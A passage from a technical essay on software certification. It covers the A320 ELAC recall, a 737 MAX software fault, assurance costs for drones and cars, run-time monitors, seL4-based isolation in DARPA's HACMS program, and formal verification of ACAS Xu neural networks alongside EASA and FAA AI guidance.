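Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has cited this stockpiling as evidence of a basic flaw in how people write software. A program in C specifies what the computer should calculate but not how long it should take, so its timing depends on the chip. The authority therefore in effect approves the program and the chip together. Lee and colleagues proposed processors with exactly repeatable timing and languages that let programmers state deadlines, so that a program could move to any chip that meets them. This would remove much of the timing work, but engineers would still have to check how the program handles failures of the new chip.

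### The A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down on its own while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. It lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the US investigators' records.

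The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports, based on the first notification from the US, that the aircraft pitched down, probably during a switchover between its two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), and that the autopilot corrected this after four to five seconds. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause in a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, and mechanics replaced it.

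On November 28, Airbus warned airlines that one type of this computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, EASA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

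The fix was to return to the previous version, L103+. *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, from ch-aviation, reports that this took a few hours at most on newer aircraft and could be done between flights, while older aircraft needed new hardware. The directive lists a separate part number for computers that cannot load software through a data connection.

Going back to L103+ was fast because it already had its evidence and approval. It also had a service record, which a corrected L104, as a new program, would have lacked. After the 737 MAX crashes, airlines had no earlier version without the fault to return to. The FAA required new flight control software, version P12.1.2, and the aircraft remained grounded in the US for about 20 months.

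The directive covered only aircraft that combined L104 with other features in the configurations listed in Airbus's *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), such as sharklets (upturned wingtips) or a function that reduces the load on the wings. The same wrong command can be more dangerous on one wing design than on another. In its title for the modification that installed L104, Airbus described it as "supporting safety beyond standard", which suggests that the company meant the update to make the aircraft safer.

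In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of these types might need the work. It allowed three hours of labor per aircraft, which would cost $255 each, or $140,250 in all. The estimate excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and the cost of canceled flights. At the same rate, labor for 6,000 aircraft would cost about $1.5 million, probably far less than developing and verifying a new version.

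The cause is still uncertain. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. The NTSB, whose investigation is still open, has recorded only that Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, also lists a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. Neither account mentions radiation. Thales, which makes the computer, said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to Hepher's *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* (2025).

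Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that the airline knew of a recurring autopilot fault during ELAC switchovers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point to the French notice, which does not mention radiation. The switchover fault and radiation explanations can both be true, because a computer with corrupted data might hand over to the other one. The notice is also a preliminary summary, so its failure to mention radiation is weak evidence either way.

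EASA's July directive keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but no longer requires L103+. Airlines may also install a later version that Airbus approves for the aircraft, so a corrected version would not need another directive.

### The navigation fault on the 737 MAX

Going back to an earlier version is not always possible. In August 2026 Boeing told airlines about a fault in the 737 MAX's flight management software, which calculates the route and vertical path that the autopilot follows. If the crew abandons a landing and then changes the planned path, the autopilot can drop into a simpler mode of pitch control, which gives the pilots more to do. Boeing had planned a permanent fix for 2028 and was trying to bring it forward, according to *Boeing identifies issue with 737 Max software that may prompt delays* (Business Standard, 2026), a Bloomberg report.

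The Canadian airline WestJet had encountered the fault in November 2024, 21 months before Boeing told its other customers. On October 2, 2026, an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and get clear indications (Ostrower, 2026, *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*). The FAA then issued a bulletin that airlines did not have to act on.

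The decision follows the usual reasoning for a function that gives a clear warning when it stops, but it depends on pilots responding well at a busy moment near the ground. The FAA has accepted a similar outcome before. In its 2020 bulletin *Flight Management Computing Software System*, it told Boeing 747 operators of numerous reports that both flight management computers had reset after a software update, and those recommendations were not mandatory either.

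Release costs could explain a delay of years for a fault of this class, although Boeing has not given them as the reason. The company would have to repeat much the same testing for this one correction as for a release containing many corrections.

Ostrower reports that US airlines had avoided the new software, version U14, for years because of this and other glitches, and kept the version that came with the first MAX aircraft in 2017. Southwest and United asked Boeing to deliver new aircraft with the older version, according to KSL's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*, and Boeing began rolling back the software to keep deliveries moving.

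That works for the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which can run either version. The newer MAX 7 and MAX 10 can run only U14. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* reports that United, which has 167 MAX 10s on order, said in September that it was not accepting new aircraft with U14. By mid-October the FAA was preparing to certify the MAX 10 with the fault still in it.

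## Applying the practices to large systems of low-cost components

An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost of certifying and updating software over hundreds of very expensive aircraft. Delivery drone fleets, flood sensor networks and family cars also run software that can hurt people when it goes wrong, but their parts are cheaper and more numerous, and most come from other companies. Researchers classify these and airliners as cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical processes. Since at least 2006, some researchers have argued that avionics methods will not scale to systems with many low-cost components.

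### Who made the argument, and on what evidence

Edward Lee, a Berkeley computer scientist, made an early version of this argument in his 2006 position paper *Cyber-Physical Systems*. He wrote that bench testing had worked reasonably well for embedded software because the programs were small and ran in boxes with no outside connections. Once the boxes are networked, nobody can test the software under all conditions.

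His extreme case of the sealed box was an aircraft manufacturer that had to buy a 50-year supply of processors at once, all from the same production line. He repeated the story in *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008), and his slides, *Time for High Confidence Software Systems*, name the aircraft as the Boeing 777. Neither paper cites a source for it. Even if the story is accurate, it shows that certified software is hard to move to new hardware, not that it is too expensive for cheap products.

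Rushby (2007) made the cost argument in *Just-in-Time Certification*, calling certification by standards "hugely expensive" and a barrier to innovation. He thought this approach worked well for systems such as airliners, where each new one closely resembles the last, but was unsuitable for systems that come in many configurations, rearrange themselves while running or change greatly over their lives, because authorities approve only complete, fixed systems.

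Sha, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2008), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, argued that perfect software components, like perfect physical devices, are rare and will stay rare. They wanted a small, formally verified part of each system to guarantee the whole system's safety. Rajkumar, Insup Lee and colleagues (2010), in another paper with that title, wrote that manufacturers lacked the technology to build large safety-critical systems affordably and on schedule. They set a goal of cutting the time and cost of testing and integrating systems such as avionics by a factor of 10 to 100.

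All of these papers set out positions and research agendas, and all predate AI systems that write proofs. Their shared point, that the methods suit closed and fixed systems, follows from how certification works. The point about cost depends on actual figures, and none of the papers measures what it would cost to apply DO-178 to a drone fleet or a sensor network.

### How many units share the cost

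Suppose that certifying a control program costs $10 million, whatever it controls.

| Product | Units sold | Certification cost per unit | Price of one unit | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 500 | $20,000 | $100 million | 0.02% |
| Drone | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100% |
| Drone | 1,000,000 | $10 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Car | 1,000,000 | $10 | $40,000 | 0.025% |

Certification adds little to the price of an airliner or a car, but it doubles the price of a drone sold in small numbers. To keep certification to 5% of the price, the drone's maker would have to sell 200,000. If AI systems made code and proof cheaper, they might cut the cost of certification by 45%, which would still leave $550 per drone for a maker selling 10,000. The cut that Rajkumar and colleagues wanted would reduce that to between $10 and $100.

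The cost also recurs with each release. By the COCOMO formula, a release that changes only 1% of a program can cost 6.7% as much as the original, or $670,000 here. Monthly releases would cost about $8 million a year, or $800 for each of 10,000 drones. A drone maker often can't combine changes into occasional releases as aircraft manufacturers do, because once attackers learn of a security flaw, every drone on the network is exposed until the maker corrects it.

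### When something is always broken

A part that fails once in 100,000 hours lasts more than 11 years on average. In a network of 10,000 such parts, one fails every ten hours:

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 0.1\ \text{failures per hour}$$

If a technician takes two days to replace each broken part in the network of 10,000, about five are broken at any moment, and all 10,000 work simultaneously less than 1% of the time. The network's designers therefore have to treat several simultaneous failures as its normal state, whereas an airliner's designers must show that it survives any single failure.

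Lee's general rule is that engineers should make each component predictable and reliable if they can, and otherwise compensate in the layer above. Wireless links lose messages, for example, so the software above them adds error-correcting codes and adapts to the conditions.

Rushby describes a similar approach for cheap sensors. Each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value, and widens the range when it detects signs that its reading may be less accurate. Suppose three altitude sensors on a drone report 98 to 102 meters, 100 to 104 meters and 110 to 112 meters. If at most one is faulty, the true altitude must lie where at least two ranges overlap, between 100 and 102 meters. In general, 2f + 1 sensors can tolerate f faulty ones. With three sensors, the method fails if two from the same production batch go wrong in the same way.

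Components that still work, but badly, are harder to handle. If each of ten components can be normal or in one of two degraded states, the system has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and one component's poor output may push its neighbors into degraded states. Rushby proposed ranking the degraded states by severity. Engineers would then make an argument for each component and each level, showing, for example, that a component's output stays at level 2 or better if its own faults and its neighbors' outputs are at level 2 or better. With three levels, ten components need 30 such arguments, which together show that the components cannot keep degrading one another.

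### Interactions that no message reveals

One hundred kinds of component can form 4,950 pairs. If engineers spent one day checking each pair, the checks would take 22.5 person-years and cost about $4.5 million. During an update, a fleet may contain several versions of each kind of component. With three versions of each, every pair has nine combinations, and the same checks would take about 200 person-years.

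Designers can rule out most pairs by restricting which components can communicate, but some interactions do not pass through the computers. Rushby's example is a jet engine and its thrust reverser. The engine must stay at idle while the reverser doors are unlatched, or it could blow them off. Engineers who looked only at the existing messages between the two controllers would not discover that the controllers also need a message requesting idle thrust. Two drones that exchange no data can still collide, or one can fly into the air pushed down by the other's rotors.

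Sha and colleagues add that human behavior can connect systems that never interact directly. For example, two unconnected navigation apps can send their users into the same side street. Certifiers deal with interactions by examining the complete aircraft, which nobody can do for a city.

### Parts without evidence and chips without fixed timing

Most off-the-shelf components come without the requirements, reviews and trace links that DO-178C calls for. A buyer could write them afterward, but that means studying someone else's design and may require the supplier's help. A drone maker that buys 10,000 sensors at $5 each pays the supplier $50,000, which gives the supplier little reason to open its records or promise not to change the part. The maker could rely on service history instead, but a sensor's record in mobile phones doesn't show how it behaves next to a vibrating motor.

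Ready-made software is also large. Linux, which many drones use, has tens of millions of lines. At the level A rates in the Eurocontrol study, verifying all of it would cost billions of dollars.

Cheap, fast processors usually have several cores, and programs running on different cores can slow each other down. In an experiment Yun describes in *CPS Applications*, activity on one core made a program on another take more than 21 times as long. At that rate, a program that normally needs 4 milliseconds of a 5-millisecond slot would take 84. The experiment comes from a 2016 paper by Valsan, Yun and Farshchi, who designed their test programs to overload the shared memory system. Ordinary programs would probably interfere much less, but a certification applicant has to account for the worst case.

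Airbus and the seL4 team have both calculated worst-case running times for software on simple chips. Lee's statement that modern processors make these times "virtually unknowable" is too strong for such chips, but it is closer to the truth for the chips in phones and many drones. In guidance issued in January 2024, the FAA asks applicants who use multicore processors to identify the ways their cores can interfere with each other and to show that the software still meets its deadlines. Switching off all but one core avoids most of the problem but leaves most of the chip unused.

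### Changing fleets and absent pilots

Drones leave a fleet when they land, run out of charge or lose their radio link, and they may rejoin later. Any of ten drones may be absent, so the fleet can form 1,023 groups. In Hecht's case of the shifting position, the software on a certified aircraft mishandled the loss of one inertial unit, even though the aircraft had only three, all permanently installed.

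Hospitals face the same problem with networked medical devices, which Sha and colleagues use as their main example. Staff may connect infusion pumps and heart monitors in a different combination for each patient, so the manufacturers cannot test every combination in advance. The devices also share a wireless network with phones and laptops, but an alert about an abnormal heartbeat still has to reach the nurses' station in time.

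Drones also lack the two trained pilots who make many failures on an airliner less severe. A drone operator may be miles away and responsible for a whole fleet. If 100 drones each need help once in ten hours and each problem takes five minutes, the operator spends 50 minutes of every hour on them, and problems will often overlap. A failure that would be minor on an airliner could destroy a drone while the operator is busy with another.

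A drone, however, has nobody on board, so whether its software needs level A evidence depends on who a crash could hit on the ground.

### What cars show

The strongest reply to the cost argument is that cheap products often sell in large numbers, which spreads the cost of verification over many units. Cars are the best test, because carmakers buy many of their parts from suppliers and sell millions of cars of a single design.

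Press reports commonly put the software in an expensive car at around 100 million lines. At about $121 a line, the middle of the Eurocontrol range for level A, verifying all of it would cost $12.1 billion, or $12,100 per car if spread over a million cars. If only 1% of the code is critical and engineers can isolate it from the rest, the cost falls to $121 per car. At that volume, high assurance is affordable for brakes and steering, but not for all of the car's software.

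Carmakers use similar methods for those parts. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, grades functions from A to D, with D the most demanding, and highly recommends MC/DC for grade D. It also lets a supplier develop a part against assumed requirements, which the carmaker must later check against its own design. This resembles the separately approved components that Rushby wanted for aircraft. But no US authority approves a car's software before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect.

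Carmakers face other problems even when they sell millions of cars. A car with twenty yes-or-no options has more than a million possible versions, so some buyers may get one that nobody has tested. Lee notes that putting a new processor in a car's engine controller requires thorough retesting, and that even a bug fix is risky because it can change the software's timing. *Cyber-physical Systems*, a paper published by the IEEE Control Systems Society, states that carmakers and suppliers still need better theory and tools for combining independently developed components while keeping the vehicle's cost to a minimum.

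Large fleets also accumulate more operating hours. Ten million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, accumulate four billion hours annually. A fault that causes a fatal failure at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would do so about four times a year. Such rare failures can be measured in a fleet this size, because a year of driving exceeds the three billion hours needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But the evidence arrives after customers have taken the risk, and an update may restart the count of hours.

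### Limiting where drones may fly

Authorities mostly regulate where and how small drones fly, rather than their software. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours and would kill anyone within a 10-square-meter area. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometer, that area contains 0.05 people on average, so the expected number of deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometer, it is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both death rates are overestimates, because many people are indoors and not every impact is fatal. But moving the flight from the city to farmland reduces the risk as much as making the drone 500 times more reliable, so that it crashes only once in 500,000 hours.

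The FAA applies this logic in Part 107, its rules for small commercial drones. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds and generally stay below 400 feet and within sight of a licensed remote pilot. The FAA does not require evidence about the drone's software. Whether a drone may fly over people depends largely on its weight and how badly it could injure someone.

The EU rules sort flights into three categories:

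- *Open*, for drones under 25 kilograms that stay within sight, below 120 meters and away from crowds. These flights need no prior authorization.
- *Specific*, for riskier flights, such as those out of the pilot's sight. The operator usually submits a risk assessment covering the people below and other aircraft nearby, and the authority demands more evidence as the risk rises.
- *Certified*, for the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers. These drones need certification much as crewed aircraft do.

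In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, without going through the full certification that an airliner needs. By law the agency had until December 7, 2026, to issue the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the rule was still at the White House, where it had been under review since July 10.

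The proposal would shift some responsibility for avoiding collisions from drones to pilots by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in certain circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. But a pilot may not see a small drone in time to yield. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the rule in January 2026. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

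The FAA is also collecting more evidence through a second phase of its BEYOND trials, which covers flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

Operating limits work only if the drone stays within them. A software fault can make it fly from the farmland into the city, so the authority may want strong evidence that the system keeping it inside its permitted area is reliable.

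### Run-time assurance on a small drone

A run-time monitor can provide that evidence without anyone verifying the main flight software. Suppose a drone must stay inside a marked area. The monitor calculates how much room it would need to stop:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t + e$$

In this formula, v is the drone's speed toward the boundary, a is the deceleration the backup controller is guaranteed to achieve, t is the delay before braking starts, and e is the possible error in the drone's position. At 20 meters per second, with a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, a half-second delay and a 5-meter position error, the drone needs 40 + 10 + 5 = 55 meters. When the distance to the boundary falls to 55 meters, the monitor disconnects the main program and the backup controller stops the drone.

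The monitor needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but they depend on facts about the drone. If a strong tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 95 meters to stop, so the developer has to choose a wind limit and make sure that nobody flies in stronger wind. In a field 100 meters across, the monitor would take over before the drone was halfway across, unless the drone flew more slowly. At 10 meters per second, it needs only 20 meters to stop.

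The position must also come from a source that the main program cannot corrupt. If the position signal disappears, the monitor has to land the drone as a precaution, which may be dangerous over a road.

Rushby suggested extending the idea to systems whose members change. Each component would publish a description of its behavior and what it needs to be safe. When components meet, software would check the combination or generate a monitor for it. For example, a drone joining a fleet might publish its stopping distance, and the others would keep at least that far away.

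Certifiers would approve the checking method in advance, rather than every possible fleet. The check might be easier than ordinary certification, because it has to cover only the configuration that exists at that moment. However, it depends on the published descriptions being true. A drone with worn motors could still publish the stopping distance it had when new.

### Isolating what nobody has verified

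Another way to handle unverified parts is to assume that they will misbehave and prove that they can't affect anything critical. Potts and colleagues claim that a company can build a million-line system this way by verifying only a few tens of thousands of lines. At their upper figure of $400 a line, 30,000 lines would cost $12 million and a million lines $400 million. Spread over 10,000 drones, even the smaller sum adds $1,200 to the cost of each. The cost is bearable only if it is spread over many products, as it can be for an operating system kernel such as seL4, which took more than 20 person-years to build and prove correct.

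DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. The vehicles included a research quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of seL4, describes the work. In 2013, professional security testers hired by DARPA took control of the original helicopter's systems and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety but had not designed it to resist attack.

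Each vehicle has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and drives the motors, and a mission computer, which handles the radio link and the camera. The redesign the article describes focused on the mission computer. On the quadcopter, the designers wanted to guarantee that only authenticated commands from the ground station reached the flight computer, that nothing else on the mission computer could send messages to the flight computer, that the encryption keys stayed secret, and that the camera software could not affect the flight.

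For the helicopter, engineers rebuilt the mission software in stages:

1. They moved the whole existing system, including Linux, into a virtual machine running on seL4. This added no protection by itself.
2. They split it into separate compartments for the ground link, camera-based navigation and the network, with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the ground link, encryption and mission management as small programs running directly on seL4, and left the camera software in its Linux compartment.
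4. They analyzed what an attacker who controlled any one compartment could do to the others.

Boeing's engineers, not formal verification researchers, did most of this work. Their partners supplied the tools, including software that generates the connections between compartments, the seL4 kernel, architecture analysis tools from Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, and Galois's programming language Ivory.

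| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code meets its specification and enforces the boundaries between compartments |
| Setting up the compartments at startup | Proof for a detailed model of the startup program, but not for its code |
| Generated code that carries messages between compartments | Proof for one type of connection |
| Ground link, encryption and mission management | Written in Ivory, which guards against crashes and memory errors but does not guarantee correct behavior |
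| Network software | Ordinary C code, carefully written |
| Linux and the camera software | None; the designers assumed that an attacker could control them |
| Argument that the whole system is secure | Informal |

The argument that false commands are kept out depends heavily on the encryption program. If that program works properly, an attacker who takes over the network software can only add or alter encrypted messages, which the program rejects. If it has a fault, the proofs about seL4 do not help, because the program is allowed to send commands to the flight computer. The analysis of the quadcopter also left out radio jamming and attacks that flood the ground link.

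In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. The testers who attacked it in flight had all the code and documentation, and the program had given them full control of the camera compartment. They compromised some of the helicopter's subsystems but could not affect its safe operation. It flew its course autonomously, and the pilot never touched the controls.

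That makes it a strong test of whether the compartments hold, although it was one demonstration on one type of aircraft. The article's claim that such systems can cost less than traditional testing comes from the kernel's developers. The helicopter is also not cheap, so the flight doesn't show that a small drone company could afford the redesign.

The method addresses the problem of missing evidence, since the engineers kept an ordinary Linux system on board without having to trust it. It is less suited to a fleet whose members change, because the developers expect diminishing returns if the architecture changes while the system is running, or if safety depends on many trusted programs or very large ones. It is also less suited to properties that isolating programs from one another cannot enforce. The proofs show that a compromised camera program cannot send commands to the flight computer,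 but they do not show that the control law is stable, or that the mission manager, which checks the data it gets from the camera, would notice a position that is plausible but wrong.

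## Verifying control functions learned from data

Engineers can build some aircraft functions by collecting examples of situations with their correct answers and training a neural network until its answers come close to the examples. This suits tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and control functions whose exact solution takes up too much memory. But DO-178C relies on tracing code to requirements, and very little of a trained network can be traced this way.

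### Weights without requirements

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights and adds the results, plus a constant called the bias. In the most common design, the node outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). In C, a layer of 50 nodes looks like this:

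```c
for (int i = 0; i < 50; i++) {
    float sum = bias[i];
    for (int j = 0; j < 50; j++) {
        sum += weight[i][j] * in[j];
    }
    out[i] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;
}
```

A developer could meet many of DO-178C's objectives for this code. A low-level requirement would be to multiply the inputs by the weights in a file, and every line would trace to it. Apart from the loops, the code has one decision with one condition. A single test usually makes that condition true for some nodes and false for others, so one or two tests achieve full MC/DC, even if the weights are random numbers.

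The network's behavior depends on its weights, and no weight traces directly to a requirement for the aircraft. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning identified this gap in its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). People write the low-level design of conventional software for other people to read, whereas a machine produces the network's.

The elevator limiter shows the difference. A programmer could write its 10-degree limit as a network with two nodes, where c is the command:

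$$\text{output} = -10 + \max(0,\; c + 10) - \max(0,\; c - 10)$$

A command of 20 gives −10 + 30 − 10 = 10, and a command of 4 gives −10 + 14 − 0 = 4. A reviewer can check each 10 against LLR-1. A network trained only on examples of commands and their limited outputs might use 50 nodes and get within a few hundredths of a degree of the right answer, but the number 10 might not appear anywhere in its weights.

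### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-studied neural networks in aviation come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It determines whether the aircraft should turn, and how hard, when another aircraft comes close. Its designers had worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

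There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

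Each network has 300 nodes in six layers of 50, and so has about 13,300 weights and biases. All the networks together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. That cannot rule out a wrong answer somewhere between the tested points.

### How Reluplex looks for a wrong answer

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that checks a neural network at every point in its input range. Like the solvers used in model checking, it searches for an input that breaks a rule.

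To prove that the two-node limiter's output never exceeds 10, the solver looks for a command c that gives an output above 10. If c is 10 or less, the second node outputs zero and the limiter's output is either −10 or c. If c is above 10, both nodes are active and the output is −10 + (c + 10) − (c − 10), which is always 10. Neither case gives an output above 10, so the solver has proved the rule. Within each case the network only adds and multiplies by constants, which a standard algorithm called simplex handles quickly.

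A network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLUs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other nodes. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the nodes, the solver could settle the rest without splitting them.

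They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem is this hard because nodes can perform logical operations, so a network can encode a logic puzzle of any difficulty. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "or".

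These are the results for the ACAS Xu networks. "Intruder" means the other aircraft.

| Rule | Proved | Broken | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never advise "clear" (two rules) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
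| Intruder near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Large height separation: never advise a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large height separation after "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Three other rules, each for one network | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

Of 171 checks, the solver proved that the property held in 130, found a violation in 36 and timed out on 5. The checks took about ten days of computing time.

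Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of one rule because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. In a DO-178C project, accepting them would mean changing a requirement after seeing the result, and somebody would have to review the change. The other violation was a real fault, in which the network's advice disagreed with the table. The remedy was to retrain the network, which can change every weight, so engineers would have to repeat all the proofs for that network.

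The proofs would not have counted under DO-333, which accepts only sound methods. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The rules also concern only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. ACAS Xu also had the advantage of a table that defines the right answer, which most networks lack.

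### How network size still limits proof

Newer tools are much faster. Many start by passing ranges of values through the network, as abstract interpretation does with ordinary code. Used alone, this method can be very imprecise. If the limiter's command lies between −1,000 and 1,000, its first node lies between 0 and 1,010 and its second between 0 and 990. Combining these ranges puts the output anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, although it always stays within ±10. The calculated range is too wide because the method treats the two nodes as independent, when both depend on the same command. Tools regain precision by recording how the nodes are related and by splitting the problem into cases, and larger networks need more of both.

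The best tools now run on graphics processors and can prove or disprove many of the ACAS Xu rules in seconds or minutes. They can also prove that small changes to a particular image will not change the answer of a network with millions of weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images, and still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

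Levy and Perl put the limit of exact verification at a few thousand nodes. Results for larger networks are consistent with this limit because they cover tiny regions around single inputs, whereas the ACAS Xu rules cover large parts of the operating range. For example, a proof that slightly altering one picture of a runway leaves the network's answer unchanged does not apply to a different picture with rain on the lens.

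Neural networks that process camera images are hard to verify both because they are large and because nobody can write a rule that defines a runway in terms of pixel values. Distance and speed have physical meanings, so engineers can write rules about them. AI systems that write proofs do not remove the second obstacle, because they need a stated rule to prove.

Levy and Perl favor statistical estimates instead. Their preferred tool makes many small random changes to an input and records how close the network comes to a wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to the results and estimates the probability of an error from the curve's tail. On ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact results and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks.

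This estimate is useful for comparing networks but is weak evidence for certification. It depends on the bell curve being accurate far from the data, much like the extrapolations that Butler and Finelli rejected. Levy and Perl concede that the scores do not always follow such a curve. An error of 1% is also large compared with the rates that aviation allows, even for major failure conditions.

### What the authorities accept in late 2026

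EASA has gone furthest in setting out what it would accept. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, introduces *learning assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in how a system learns from data. An applicant first defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as altitudes, weather and runway types. It then shows that the training data are correct and represent those conditions, and that the trained network performs well on data it has not seen and tolerates disturbances to its inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from a German Aerospace Center project, applies this method to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and describes the operating conditions in more detail than earlier work did.

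EASA says in a guidance paper, which is not a rule, that it will at first accept only systems whose learned parts contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no correct answers attached, it will accept only level D.

The draft industry standard, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, has a similar limit. SAE International and EUROCAE began developing it together in 2019. The version that the committee described in August 2025 applies only up to level C and covers only networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they are installed. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial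 and error, is due in June 2027.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Scope and software level |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024; not binding | Level C at most; level D for unsupervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on August 12, 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a person present |
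| EASA rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Level C at most; labeled examples, no learning in service |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | Principles only; sets no software level |

The EASA proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general requirements to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include this second proposal in the recent work it described to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

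The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its roadmap calls for introducing AI in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to assure because the program changes after approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

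EASA and the draft standard do not allow a learned function to help move the elevators if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The collision avoidance software on airliners is typically level B, so even the ACAS Xu networks might not qualify.

### Copying a trained network onto the aircraft

Engineers train a network on one kind of computer and run it in flight on another, so they also have to show that the implemented network behaves like the trained one. The draft standard has two development cycles for this, one to design and train the network and one to implement it. An unambiguous written description of the network connects the two cycles.

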